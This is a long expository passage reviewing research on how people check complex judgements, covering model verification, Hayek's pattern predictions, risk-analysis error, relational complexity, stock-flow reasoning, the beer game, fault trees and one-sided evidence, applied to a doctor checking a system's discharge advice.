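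But she has to think of the missing factor first, and the experiments on missing factors address how often people do. The E-value is a threshold. Judging whether any real factor exceeds it takes medical knowledge, and the answer depends on what the study has already adjusted for. Two studies with the same E-value are not equally safe if one has adjusted for income, education and housing and the other only for a college degree. No fixed value counts as safe either, because counting recoveries instead of failures in the hospital's records changes the E-value from 2.37 to 1.79. VanderWeele and Ding add that the method leaves out measurement error, missing data and bias in who entered the study. It also concerns an association in data already collected, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether the next year will resemble the last.

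### Models of open systems

Many judgements come from a model of a whole system, such as a forecast of how waste will spread through groundwater over centuries. Oreskes and colleagues explain that nobody can verify these models, both because the systems are open and because more than one model can fit the same observations. Hydrologists measure small samples of rock and use them to estimate values for blocks that may be kilometres across. More sampling can't remove all the uncertainty, because knowing the rock perfectly would mean digging it all up. If the model's output disagrees with what hydrologists observe, they know that something is wrong but may not know what. If it agrees, a different model might fit the observations equally well, which is the problem of the two hospitals on a larger scale.

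Modellers often tune a model on one part of their data and compare it with the rest, and some call the second step verification. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fits the remaining data poorly, so the modellers tune it again and the comparison becomes part of the tuning. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". A hospital buying a risk model could likewise ask whether anyone adjusted it after seeing how it did on the test patients.

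A review of five groundwater studies compared forecasts with what happened afterwards. None of the models had predicted accurately, although such models often matched past data well. The forecasts usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a later change.

Researchers on the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada argued that a model only has to be good enough for its purpose, which in their case was complying with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answer that this leaves open whether the regulations are good enough. Another group of hydrologists wrote that they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues call this commendably honest, but expect the public to react differently to it than to a "verified" model. Part of the disagreement is about words. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists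 and others calling validation essential, impossible, or possible only in the sense of showing a model to be wrong. The engineering researchers Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, distinguish checking that a program solves its equations correctly from checking that the equations describe the world. People can do the first with high confidence, but the second is the bottleneck.

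The logical argument alone gives a checker little help, because it applies equally to the best model in physics and the worst in hydrology. Oreskes and colleagues accept that confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful tests. The failed forecasts are stronger evidence, but five groundwater studies are a small sample, and they concern long forecasts for single sites. A hospital checking its discharge advice is in a much better position, because it can compare that advice with what happens to many patients over a short period.

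### Predicting patterns instead of particulars

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished systems in which only the mix of elements matters from systems in which it also matters how the elements connect. In the first kind, which he called unorganised complexity, frequencies can replace facts about each element. In the second, organised complexity, a specific prediction requires full information about every element. Economists never have that, because the relevant facts are scattered among everyone who buys and sells. Hayek concluded that economists can make only *pattern predictions*. For example, they can describe the conditions under which supply will match demand, but not the prices at which this will happen.

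He also thought that people treat a factor as important because they can measure it. He was criticizing the view that governments could secure full employment by keeping up total spending, which he said economists had accepted largely because there were numbers to support it. A system trained on a database is similarly limited, since it can learn only from what somebody entered. A checker who demands figures for every objection makes this worse, because she will reject any objection about an unmeasured factor.

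In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scheall finds two problems in Hayek, who spelled out only one of them. In the data problem, the theory includes the right variables but nobody can fill in their values. In the theory problem, the theory leaves out some of the variables. If a patient's record has a blank field for whether the patient lives alone, that is a data problem, and a phone call fixes it. It is a theory problem if nobody knows that living alone matters, because then the record has no field for it and nobody calls to ask.

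Hayek's criticism could also be made of his own diagnosis. He thought distorted prices and wages caused unemployment and admitted that measurement could not confirm this, yet he was confident enough to blame the rival policy for the inflation of the 1970s. In his defence, he said that a general rise in wages that did not cause unemployment, with a constant money supply, would count against his view.

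Hayek's contrast between particulars and patterns also leaves out probabilities. He compares the economist's problem to predicting a ball game between players of about equal skill, which would require facts such as each player's state of attention. A bookmaker without those facts can still give the home side a 60 per cent chance, and anyone can check a few hundred such estimates against the results. Predictions of a 4 per cent risk of readmission can be checked in the same way. Hayek's warning applies most strongly when there are too few cases for this kind of check, as with the effect of a new tax on one country. A checker then has some reason to take the predicted direction seriously but not to rely on the precise figure.

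### Explanations nobody has thought of

Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock, and got 20 to 40 million years. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which was unknown when he first made the calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses this error alongside the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The bomb's designers understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. A sharp colleague might have caught that omission, but no colleague could have caught Kelvin's.

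In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford made a general argument from cases like Kelvin's. Scientists often reason by elimination, listing the possible explanations and accepting the one that survives the evidence. This works only if the right explanation is on the list, and Stanford argues from the history of science that it often was not. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without thinking of later alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well. Stanford sees no good reason to think that scientists today are better at thinking of the alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

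Stanford's critics reply that science now has far more people and better instruments to find rival explanations. He has answered that peer review and large grants may make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. A more useful reply for a checker is that a theory can be wrong and still good enough. Ord and colleagues note that Newton's mechanics, though wrong, is adequate for many purposes but clearly inadequate for the orbits of electrons. An unconceived alternative is therefore most dangerous where a judgement goes beyond the conditions in which people have tested the theory behind it.

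Diagnosis often works by elimination too. Suppose a doctor lists three diseases and, assuming the patient has one of them, the evidence makes one 90 per cent likely. If one in ten such patients has something else, the real probability is 81 per cent. A hospital can estimate the proportion with an unlisted disease by counting how often the final diagnosis was missing from the first list, but a one-off judgement has no past cases to count.

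### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The same correction has a much larger effect on claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the analysis is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that a risk report gives $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster if the report is right, when the reader wants to know $P(X)$. If $q$ is the chance that the analysis is unsound, the two are related by

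$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,(1-q) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,q.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that its analysis is unsound, and the chance of disaster in that case is also one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the report's figure would barely change the risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below $10^{-40}$. If there is any realistic chance that this estimate is mistaken, a reader can treat the number as zero and still not know the risk.

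A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. They divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. An analysis of an earlier American collider put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year, using about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

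Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest term to estimate is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not make the thing dangerous. In their case study, the American collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They repaired the argument and arrived at a lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues also argue that if 1,000 expected deaths were the acceptable limit for the LHC, and its safety report had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it overly bold to assume so without an argument. Somebody who sees no plausible way for a collider to destroy the planet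 will find 0.15 per cent absurdly high. The formula shows that this disagreement is about $P(X \mid \neg A)$, but it cannot resolve it.

Some readers object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that people can know some tiny probabilities, such as the odds in a lottery, though people design a lottery to be as closed a system as possible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing catastrophic risks, argues that a similar worry about tiny probabilities of enormous harm hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

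Model error matters much less when the estimate is not tiny. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the analysis behind the 4 per cent risk of readmission is unsound, and that the risk is then 12 per cent. The corrected figure is 4.08 per cent, and no doctor would act differently. A checker can therefore reserve this kind of suspicion for probabilities near zero or 100 per cent.

For those claims, a second argument helps more than a more precise version of the first. If two arguments for safety each have one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example above, the part of the risk that comes from error then drops from one in a million to one in a billion. The gain shrinks or disappears if both arguments rest on the same hidden assumption. The LHC's defenders first argued that black holes should evaporate.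 They added that if black holes didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, which would have made those produced by cosmic rays visibly destructive. In case that argument failed too, they argued that the survival of dense stars showed black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

Ord and colleagues also recommend testing the same analysis's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. If a system puts the chance of a fatal dosing error on a ward at one in a million, it should also be able to forecast how many minor dosing errors the ward will have this year, which the nurses can count.

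## Experiments on people reasoning about interacting variables

People can see every relevant variable and still fail to combine them. Psychologists have tested this with problems ranging from a few bars on a graph to a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. In almost all of these experiments, people produced their own answers, so it is unclear what the results imply for someone checking an answer.

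### How many variables a person can relate at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips define the difficulty of a mental step by how many variables a person has to relate to one another at the same time. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), they note that counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each one is easy. They contrast this with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. The puzzle is hard even though everyone knows the order of the days, because no part of the first clause means much without the others. They estimate that people can handle roughly one relation among four variables at once, and call this a soft limit.

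People work around the limit by splitting a problem into smaller steps, or by *chunking*, which means treating several things as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press summary of later work by Halford's group, gives the example of a baker for whom creaming butter, sugar and egg together is a single step. Doctors chunk when they divide a patient's pulse by the blood pressure to get the *shock index*, a number that tends to rise when someone is losing blood. But Halford, Wilson and Phillips say that chunking makes some of the relations inside the chunk inaccessible. A doctor who looks only at the index may miss that a patient's heart tablets are slowing the pulse, which makes the index look better than it should.

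To measure the limit itself, the researchers needed a task that made both of these tricks difficult. In *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), they showed 30 academics bar graphs of interactions between made-up variables and asked them to complete a description of each graph so that it matched the bars. The academics were used to interpreting this kind of data, but they had no ready-made chunks for variables that didn't exist.

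Interactions are also hard to split into smaller parts. Suppose the bars show how many patients recover on a high and a low dose of a drug. Comparing two bars gives the effect of the dose. A two-way interaction is a difference between two such effects, say in old and young patients. A three-way interaction is a difference between *those* differences, say in women and men, and a four-way interaction is a difference between two three-way interactions. If each variable has two values, a four-way interaction involves 16 bars and a five-way interaction 32. A person who covers up half the bars can still describe what happens in the other half, but can't tell whether there is an interaction among all the variables.

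The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell, and some said things like "I just lost track."

This small study used only one type of puzzle, but it is closer to checking than most research in this field, because the academics had all the data in front of them and only had to find the statement that fitted. A checker trying to confirm a five-way interaction from a graph would probably do as badly as the academics did, but may rarely need to, because interactions among that many variables are often small. The limit applies only to variables that interact, so a doctor can still keep a simple tally of warning signs.

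In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that a worker past the limit may revert to a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. A doctor who did this would be comparing the system's advice with a simplified view of the patient based on three variables. If the two disagreed, the doctor's simplified view could easily be at fault.

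### Quantities that build up over time

People also make mistakes with only two variables if they have to work out the combined effect over time. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students on an MIT course a graph with one line showing how many people entered a shop in each minute of a half-hour and another showing how many left. All the students had taken calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers asked them when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the shop was fullest and when it was emptiest.

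If $N_t$ is the number of people in the shop after minute $t$, and $I_t$ and $O_t$ are the numbers who enter and leave during that minute, then

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + I_t - O_t.$$

Participants could answer without doing this sum thirty times. The shop fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, when the lines for people entering and leaving cross. After that it empties, so it must be emptiest either at the start or at the end. The area between the lines is twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so the shop loses more people than it gained and is emptiest at minute 30.

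Of the students, 96 per cent found when the most people entered and 95 per cent found when the most left, so they could read the graph. But only 44 per cent found when the shop was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Difficulty comparing the two areas apparently did not cause these errors, since 12 members of MIT's support staff all picked the larger one when asked.

Asked when the shop was fullest, 29 per cent of participants wrongly chose minute 8, when it was *filling* fastest. About as many thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when it was emptying fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a quantity that builds up (a *stock*) should look like the *flows* that change it. The assumption is correct in the special case where the net flow grows exponentially, as $e^{gt}$, because the stock then grows as $e^{gt}/g$, which has the same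 shape. It fails in most other cases. For example, a government's debt keeps rising while its deficit falls, until the deficit reaches zero.

The researchers then tried to make the problem easier. They cut the half-hour to 12 minutes, changed the display, and replaced the shop with a bathtub or a pair of moving cars. They also let some students leave early for getting everything right.

| Version | Participants | Found the fullest point | Found the emptiest point |
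|---|---|---|---|
| Original line graph | 173 on the MIT course | 44% | 31% |
| 12 minutes, line graph | 63 on the MIT course | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 on the MIT course | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | 78 on the MIT course | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in words | 59 on the MIT course | 47% | 42% |
| Water in a bathtub | 13 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | 23% | 31% |
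| Distance between two cars | 16 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | 38% | 31% |
| Early release for correct answers (first attempt) | 32 George Mason undergraduates | 16% | 13% |

None of these changes made a statistically significant difference compared with its own comparison group. For the bathtub and the cars, this is weak evidence, because with so few people only a very large effect would have been detectable. The bar graph may have helped a little. Still, too much data is unlikely to explain scores near 50 per cent on a problem with twelve pairs of small numbers.

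The students who could leave early were told after each attempt which answers were wrong, then tried again. By the second attempt 28 per cent had found the fullest point, and by the sixth 81 per cent had. Some later successes may have been guesses, since each wrong answer ruled out another minute. A few students did not succeed within the hour. Many of the students expressed disbelief when told that their first answers were wrong.

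Another group of students got a warm-up in which ten people entered a shop and five left every minute. The shop started empty, and the students had to write down how many people were in it after each of five minutes. Almost half got this wrong, mostly by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. They made this mistake because they confused the change in a quantity with the quantity itself, not because they were overloaded.

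A checker with this confusion will reject some correct judgements. Cronin and colleagues give the example of greenhouse gases, which people were emitting about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If emissions fall, the amount in the air will keep rising until emissions drop to the rate of removal. A forecast of this rise is correct, but it looks wrong to anyone who expects the amount to fall with emissions. On a ward, a system might warn that a patient is still accumulating fluid after the nurses have slowed the drip. The warning is right if more fluid is still going in than coming out, but a doctor may think the system hasn't accounted for the slower drip.

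Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, tested whether medical experience helps by giving the shop graph to 180 medical students and 180 other students under six different labels. When the lines stood for a patient's drip and urine, 33 per cent of the medical students found when the patient held the most fluid, compared with 3 per cent of the others. When the lines stood for processes affecting bone, blood glucose or body temperature, fewer than 15 per cent of either group found the peak, and the groups did not differ significantly. The medical students did best on the original shop problem, which 69 per cent of them solved, compared with 27 per cent of the others. This suggests that their advantage had little to do with medicine. Medical students with more training did no better than those with less.

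The glucose and temperature versions are awkward, because hormones do not add to or drain blood sugar the way taps and plugs change the water in a bath. Knowing some physiology could even make them harder. The fluid version is sound, and two-thirds of the medical students got it wrong. But they averaged only a year and a half of medical school, so the result may not hold for a doctor who has managed drips for twenty years.

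Unlike the four-variable limit, this failure seems to be something that can be partly corrected. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, a study from India, cites earlier research in which students relied less on the heuristic after learning the basic principles of stocks and flows. Practice on simulations has also helped, though *Experience in a Climate Microworld* points out that people may have learned only the surface details of the problem they practised on. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, a nudge towards forecasting improved people's decisions when it was closely tied to the decision, but spending time reading the graph did not. A hospital could similarly ask the doctor to sketch how she expects the patient's fluids to change before she sees the system's forecast.

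### Running a simulated town

Graphs leave out much of what makes real systems difficult. In the mid-1970s, German psychologists began to put people in charge of simulated places instead. One of them, Dietrich Dörner, explained the idea in a yearbook report. He wrote that most people who write to newspapers about complex political problems believe they would do much better if someone let them try, and the simulations gave people a way to try.

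Their most elaborate simulation was Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. Students acted as its mayor for ten simulated years over ten hours. Dörner and Funke (2017) report in *Complex Problem Solving* that scores on conventional intelligence tests did not predict who did well. The better mayors stayed calm and switched easily between analysing details and considering the town as a whole.

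Dörner and Funke also describe mistakes that recur in work with complex systems. People react to the latest feedback, gather information selectively and don't test their hypotheses enough. They jump from one subject to another, which researchers call "thematic vagabonding". Under pressure, people reflect less, act faster and are more willing to take risks. Their explanations become more sweeping, and they test them less.

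Some of these habits could harm a checker's work as much as a mayor's. A doctor checking a recommendation also has to choose which pages of the record to open, and if she opens only the ones that fit her first impression, her review adds little. Other habits matter less for her, because approving a single recommendation doesn't require planning ten years of policy.

Lohhausen is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes people make than about how badly they do, because there is no agreed best policy to score a mayor against. Funke, in *Solving Complex Problems*, reports Opwis and Spada's argument that experiments can reveal almost nothing about people's thinking if nobody knows whether the task can be solved or how the participants picture the system. Lohhausen's 2,000 variables also make it hard to separate the effect of the interactions from the effect of the system's size.

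Funke therefore used much smaller systems and changed one feature at a time. In one experiment, people used poison, vermin eaters and fertiliser to control the insects, leaves and water pollution in an imaginary ecosystem. They had four rounds to explore it and then one to steer it to a target. Adding connections between the variables made people worse at understanding and controlling the system. Delays also had a harmful effect, but apparently a smaller one.

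A delay can be enough to make most people fail at controlling even a single variable. Funke describes an experiment by Reichert and Dörner in which 54 students had to keep a cold store at the right temperature by turning a wheel, because the automatic control had broken down. The temperature responded late, and only a fifth of the students succeeded. Those who struggled often turned the wheel again as soon as they saw a reading, before their previous turn had taken effect.

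### The beer game

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied delays in a business setting with the Beer Distribution Game. Each player manages one link in a supply chain, orders beer from the next link up, and waits for it to arrive. The aim is to keep costs down by holding enough stock without letting it pile up. Sterman describes a player's order in any week by a rule that can be written as

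$$\text{order} = \max\big(0,\; L + a(S^* - S) + b(P^* - P)\big).$$

Here $L$ is how much the player expects to sell, $S$ is the stock in hand and $P$ is the beer ordered but not yet delivered. The stars mark the levels the player wants, and $a$ and $b$ are how strongly the player reacts to each gap. Sterman found that the rule explained players' orders well and the players failed to take proper account of $P$.

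He compares someone who ignores $P$ to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet. Suppose a shop is 100 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and sales are steady. The manager orders 100 extra cases each week for four weeks because the shortage remains. When the first 100 arrive, the shortage is over, but 300 unwanted cases are still on the way. The manager then cuts his orders sharply, so the supplier's orders surge and then slump.

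The players produced large swings of this kind, and the average team's costs were about ten times a benchmark. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings still appeared when every player knew the distribution of customer demand, which suggests that they were not just a reasonable response to unpredictable customers.

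A checker who thinks like these players would reject good advice. If a system recommends ordering nothing while the shelves are nearly empty, anyone who has forgotten the 400 cases on the way will think this is an obvious mistake. The system could easily show that number next to the recommendation, but misplaced blame is harder to correct this way. A manager who believes that customers are causing the swings will look for a better demand forecast and may approve one, although the problem is how he places his orders.

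### People who can control what they can't explain

Some people can control a system without being able to describe it. Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people manage a simulated sugar factory. As Dörner and Funke summarise the result, the best performers could run it without explicit knowledge of how the variables were related. Broadbent and two colleagues found a similar gap between what people did and what they said when they tried to control unemployment and inflation in an imaginary country by changing taxes and government spending. In the cold-store experiment too, some of the students who succeeded couldn't state the rules they were using.

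This is a good reason not to treat someone's failure to explain a judgement as proof of incompetence. An experienced nurse may be right that a patient is getting worse even if she can't say which signs she is responding to. If a hospital accepts only objections that come with a reason, it will lose some of this knowledge.

It is less clear how much this skill helps people check judgements. The people in these experiments acted, saw what happened and adjusted, often dozens of times. A doctor who approves discharges may never hear what happened to the patients, so she may have no chance to develop the same skill. People who can control a factory also may not be able to tell whether someone else's forecast about it is correct, just as a driver can keep a car in its lane without being able to judge an engineer's estimate of its stopping distance. The nurse's hunch is most credible if she has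 seen many similar patients and learned how they fared.

### How well the laboratory stands in for real work

Most of these experiments deliberately made prior knowledge useless or used participants who had none. Halford's group invented variables so that nobody could chunk them, and the students who played mayor of Lohhausen had no experience of local government. A doctor, by contrast, has spent years learning which signs go together. Dörner and Funke accept that research with experts is quite different from research on tasks that require no prior knowledge, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips list expertise among the other factors that affect how hard a problem is.

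Expertise probably lets a person handle more familiar variables by grouping several into one. It should help less with a combination that no expert has met before. Expertise also may not carry over automatically, since training in calculus did not prevent the mistake in the stock-flow experiments. However, present evidence does not justify using the students' scores to estimate how often senior doctors or engineers make mistakes in their own fields.

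Researchers also disagree about how large the systems should be. Large simulations take hours and are hard to score, so test designers moved to small ones. The 2012 round of PISA, an international assessment of school pupils, used simple ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players. Another widely used test, MicroDYN, gives people about three minutes to explore a system with a few variables joined by simple linear equations. Its supporters can point out that it predicts school grades slightly better than reasoning tests alone.

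Dörner and Funke object that people can solve these small systems just by varying one thing at a time and seeing what changes. They doubt that any manager runs a business that way, and think the tests have lost the features that made complex problems interesting. Funke warned elsewhere that minimal complex systems "run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems". *The Impact of Symmetry*, a study of how such tests relate to reasoning and working memory, also cautions that MicroDYN may make different demands from another simulation used in earlier work.

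Both sides have a point. A small linear system has a known right answer, but people may do well on it mainly because they have learned the strategy. A simulated town with 2,000 variables is more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret. Checkers can probably learn most from experiments on systems in between, such as Funke's ecosystem, where the researchers knew the correct structure and could still add connections and delays.

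A doctor can't vary one thing at a time in a patient, but she could change one input to the system at a time and watch the risk estimate. That would expose some gross errors, such as a risk estimate that falls when the patient's kidneys get worse. It could miss errors that appear only when two inputs change together.

### From finding an answer to checking one

Unlike the students in the shop experiment, a checker is given a proposed answer. If someone tells her that the shop was fullest at minute 13 because more people entered than left until then and more left than entered afterwards, she can confirm it from the graph in seconds. Cronin and colleagues compare their problem to puzzles that are easy once a person finds the right way to look at them. A system that explains its answer gives the checker that way of looking. Many more people than the 44 per cent who found the answer alone may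 therefore recognise it when given an explanation, though the experiment did not test this.

The answer alone would probably help much less. Someone who is sure that the shop was fullest at minute 8 would have no reason to change their answer to minute 13, and may conclude that the system is faulty.

A proposed answer helps less when the interaction is high-order. Confirming a description of 32 bars takes the same comparisons as completing one, so the academics' failure on five-way interactions probably extends to checking them. Confirming by eye that the interaction is absent would be just as hard. The checker would have to rely on a statistical test or on the system's record.

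Adding more checkers might not help, because people tend to make the same mistake. About one in six of the George Mason students who could leave early identified on the first attempt when the shop was fullest. More than half of those in the experiment who got it wrong chose the moment when the shop was filling fastest. If the George Mason students had voted as a panel, they would have chosen the popular wrong answer.

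Low confidence is a useful warning sign for only some of these mistakes. The academics became less confident as the interactions became harder, so a doctor in the same position might notice that she did not understand the case and pass it to someone with better tools. But many of the students who misread the shop were confident. A rule that lets doctors refer cases they feel unsure about would catch the first kind of mistake, but would not help when a doctor confidently dismisses a correct warning about a patient's fluids.

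## Experiments on whether people notice missing factors

In the experiments on interactions, people had all the data they needed. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a large part of the relevant information is missing. A *fault tree* is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of nuclear reactors and other systems too new to have much of a record. Anyone deciding whether to trust such an estimate needs to notice if the diagram leaves out a branch.

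### A car that won't start

The researchers' tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw this version, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for. The researchers warned in the instructions that the categories shown "probably don't cover all possibilities".

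People who notice that branches are missing should move those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports what the students did and the results of a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Failures per 100 blamed on | 93 students, full tree | 29 students, three branches removed | 13 mechanics, full tree | 16 mechanics, three branches removed |
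|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 10.8 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 24.8 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| All other problems, if the missing share had moved there | | 46.8 | | 44.1 |

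Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When the tree omitted those branches, students should have attributed 39 more failures to "all other problems", but they added only 6, about 16 per cent of the missing share. They assigned the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students whose tree omitted the battery, fuel and engine branches did a little better. They attributed 23 failures to "all other problems" when they should have attributed 61, so they moved about 28 per cent of the missing share to that category.

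Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share, though there were so few of them that the difference from the students could be chance. Their failure is still striking because the missing branches included the ignition system, one of the most familiar faults in their trade. Mechanics who saw the full tree thought it caused a quarter of all failures, second only to the battery.

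In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that students who saw a tree with missing branches thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. For a checker, this error is worse than dividing the blame wrongly. Suppose a system lists the ways a patient could get into trouble after discharge but leaves out that nobody at home can look after him. A doctor who behaved like these students would think the total risk was lower because the list was shorter.

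### Why "all other problems" stayed small

These figures compare two groups' opinions, so they show that the groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth about cars. The students with the full tree may have overrated mischief because they saw it in print. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky write in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that, more generally, spelling out the components of a possibility usually makes people think it more likely. If that happened here, the full tree exaggerated the missing share, and "all other problems" should have risen by less than 39.

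On the other hand, the students may have noticed even less than the 16 per cent suggests. People who divide a total among categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. An equal share is 14 per cent with seven categories and 25 per cent with four, so removing three branches makes it 1.75 times as large. The first group's figure for "all other problems" became 1.8 times as large, about what we would expect if nobody had thought about the ignition. Starting from equal shares can't fully explain the other results, because the figure nearly tripled for the other group of students and more than tripled for the mechanics.

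Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is *availability*. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that aren't on the page don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity about what each branch covers. For example, someone without a mischief branch could reasonably count a stolen battery as a battery problem. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

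The original instructions gave people some reason to make that assumption, since they described the listed branches as "major" deficiencies. A student who knew little about cars could reasonably have concluded that anything left out was minor, though this was less reasonable for a mechanic. A doctor reading the output of an expensive, officially approved system has at least as much reason as the students to assume that the list is complete. Even if the wording does explain the results, doctors could therefore make the same mistake.

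*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by missing branches, but still didn't adjust fully. This fits the first explanation, because experts can think of more of the missing causes, and the second, because they have a clearer idea of which faults belong to which branch.

Experts have missed things in real designs too. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. They also cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. This is weaker evidence than seven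 separate failures would be, because one unusual feature of the clay could have misled all the engineers.

### Hearing one side of a case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the omission obvious, whereas people looking at fault trees had to notice for themselves that something was missing. They gave students short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative had refused to stop talking to employees on a drugstore's shop floor, and he sued the store for false arrest. Some students read the arguments for both sides and voted as jurors. Others read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

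The researchers told the second group repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. They also kept new facts out of the arguments and made each side's case easy to guess from the background. The students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, compared with 11.3 among students who had read both.

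Each student also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number of votes. The range averaged 10.4 votes for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. The difference is small, but students who hadn't heard half the arguments should have given the wider ranges. Those who had read only the plaintiff's side were also less accurate, missing by an average of about 4.4 votes, compared with 3.6 for those who had read both. Students who had read only the defendant's side did as well as the jurors. Over the six cases, the ranges narrowed for students with partial information and widened for those with full information.

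The bias was larger when actors playing lawyers presented two of the cases on video. The two groups that had each heard only one side then differed by almost 5 votes out of 20. In the written version, the bias was greatest when both sides had strong and about equally persuasive arguments, which is when the missing side matters most.

Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends mainly on how well the information they have fits together. Someone who hears only one side's arguments doesn't have to deal with the conflict between the two sides. A recommendation with five reasons for discharge and none against is similarly coherent, so it could make a doctor more confident than a balanced summary would, even if she knows the system shows only the reasons that support its advice.

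People sometimes take missing information into account. Brenner and colleagues mention studies in which people judged things described by several attributes. When one attribute was missing, people seemed to assume that it was below average, so they marked down anything with an incomplete description. A checker may therefore treat a blank field in a patient's record as a bad sign and still not notice that the record has no field for something important.

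### Thinking that one understands the mechanism

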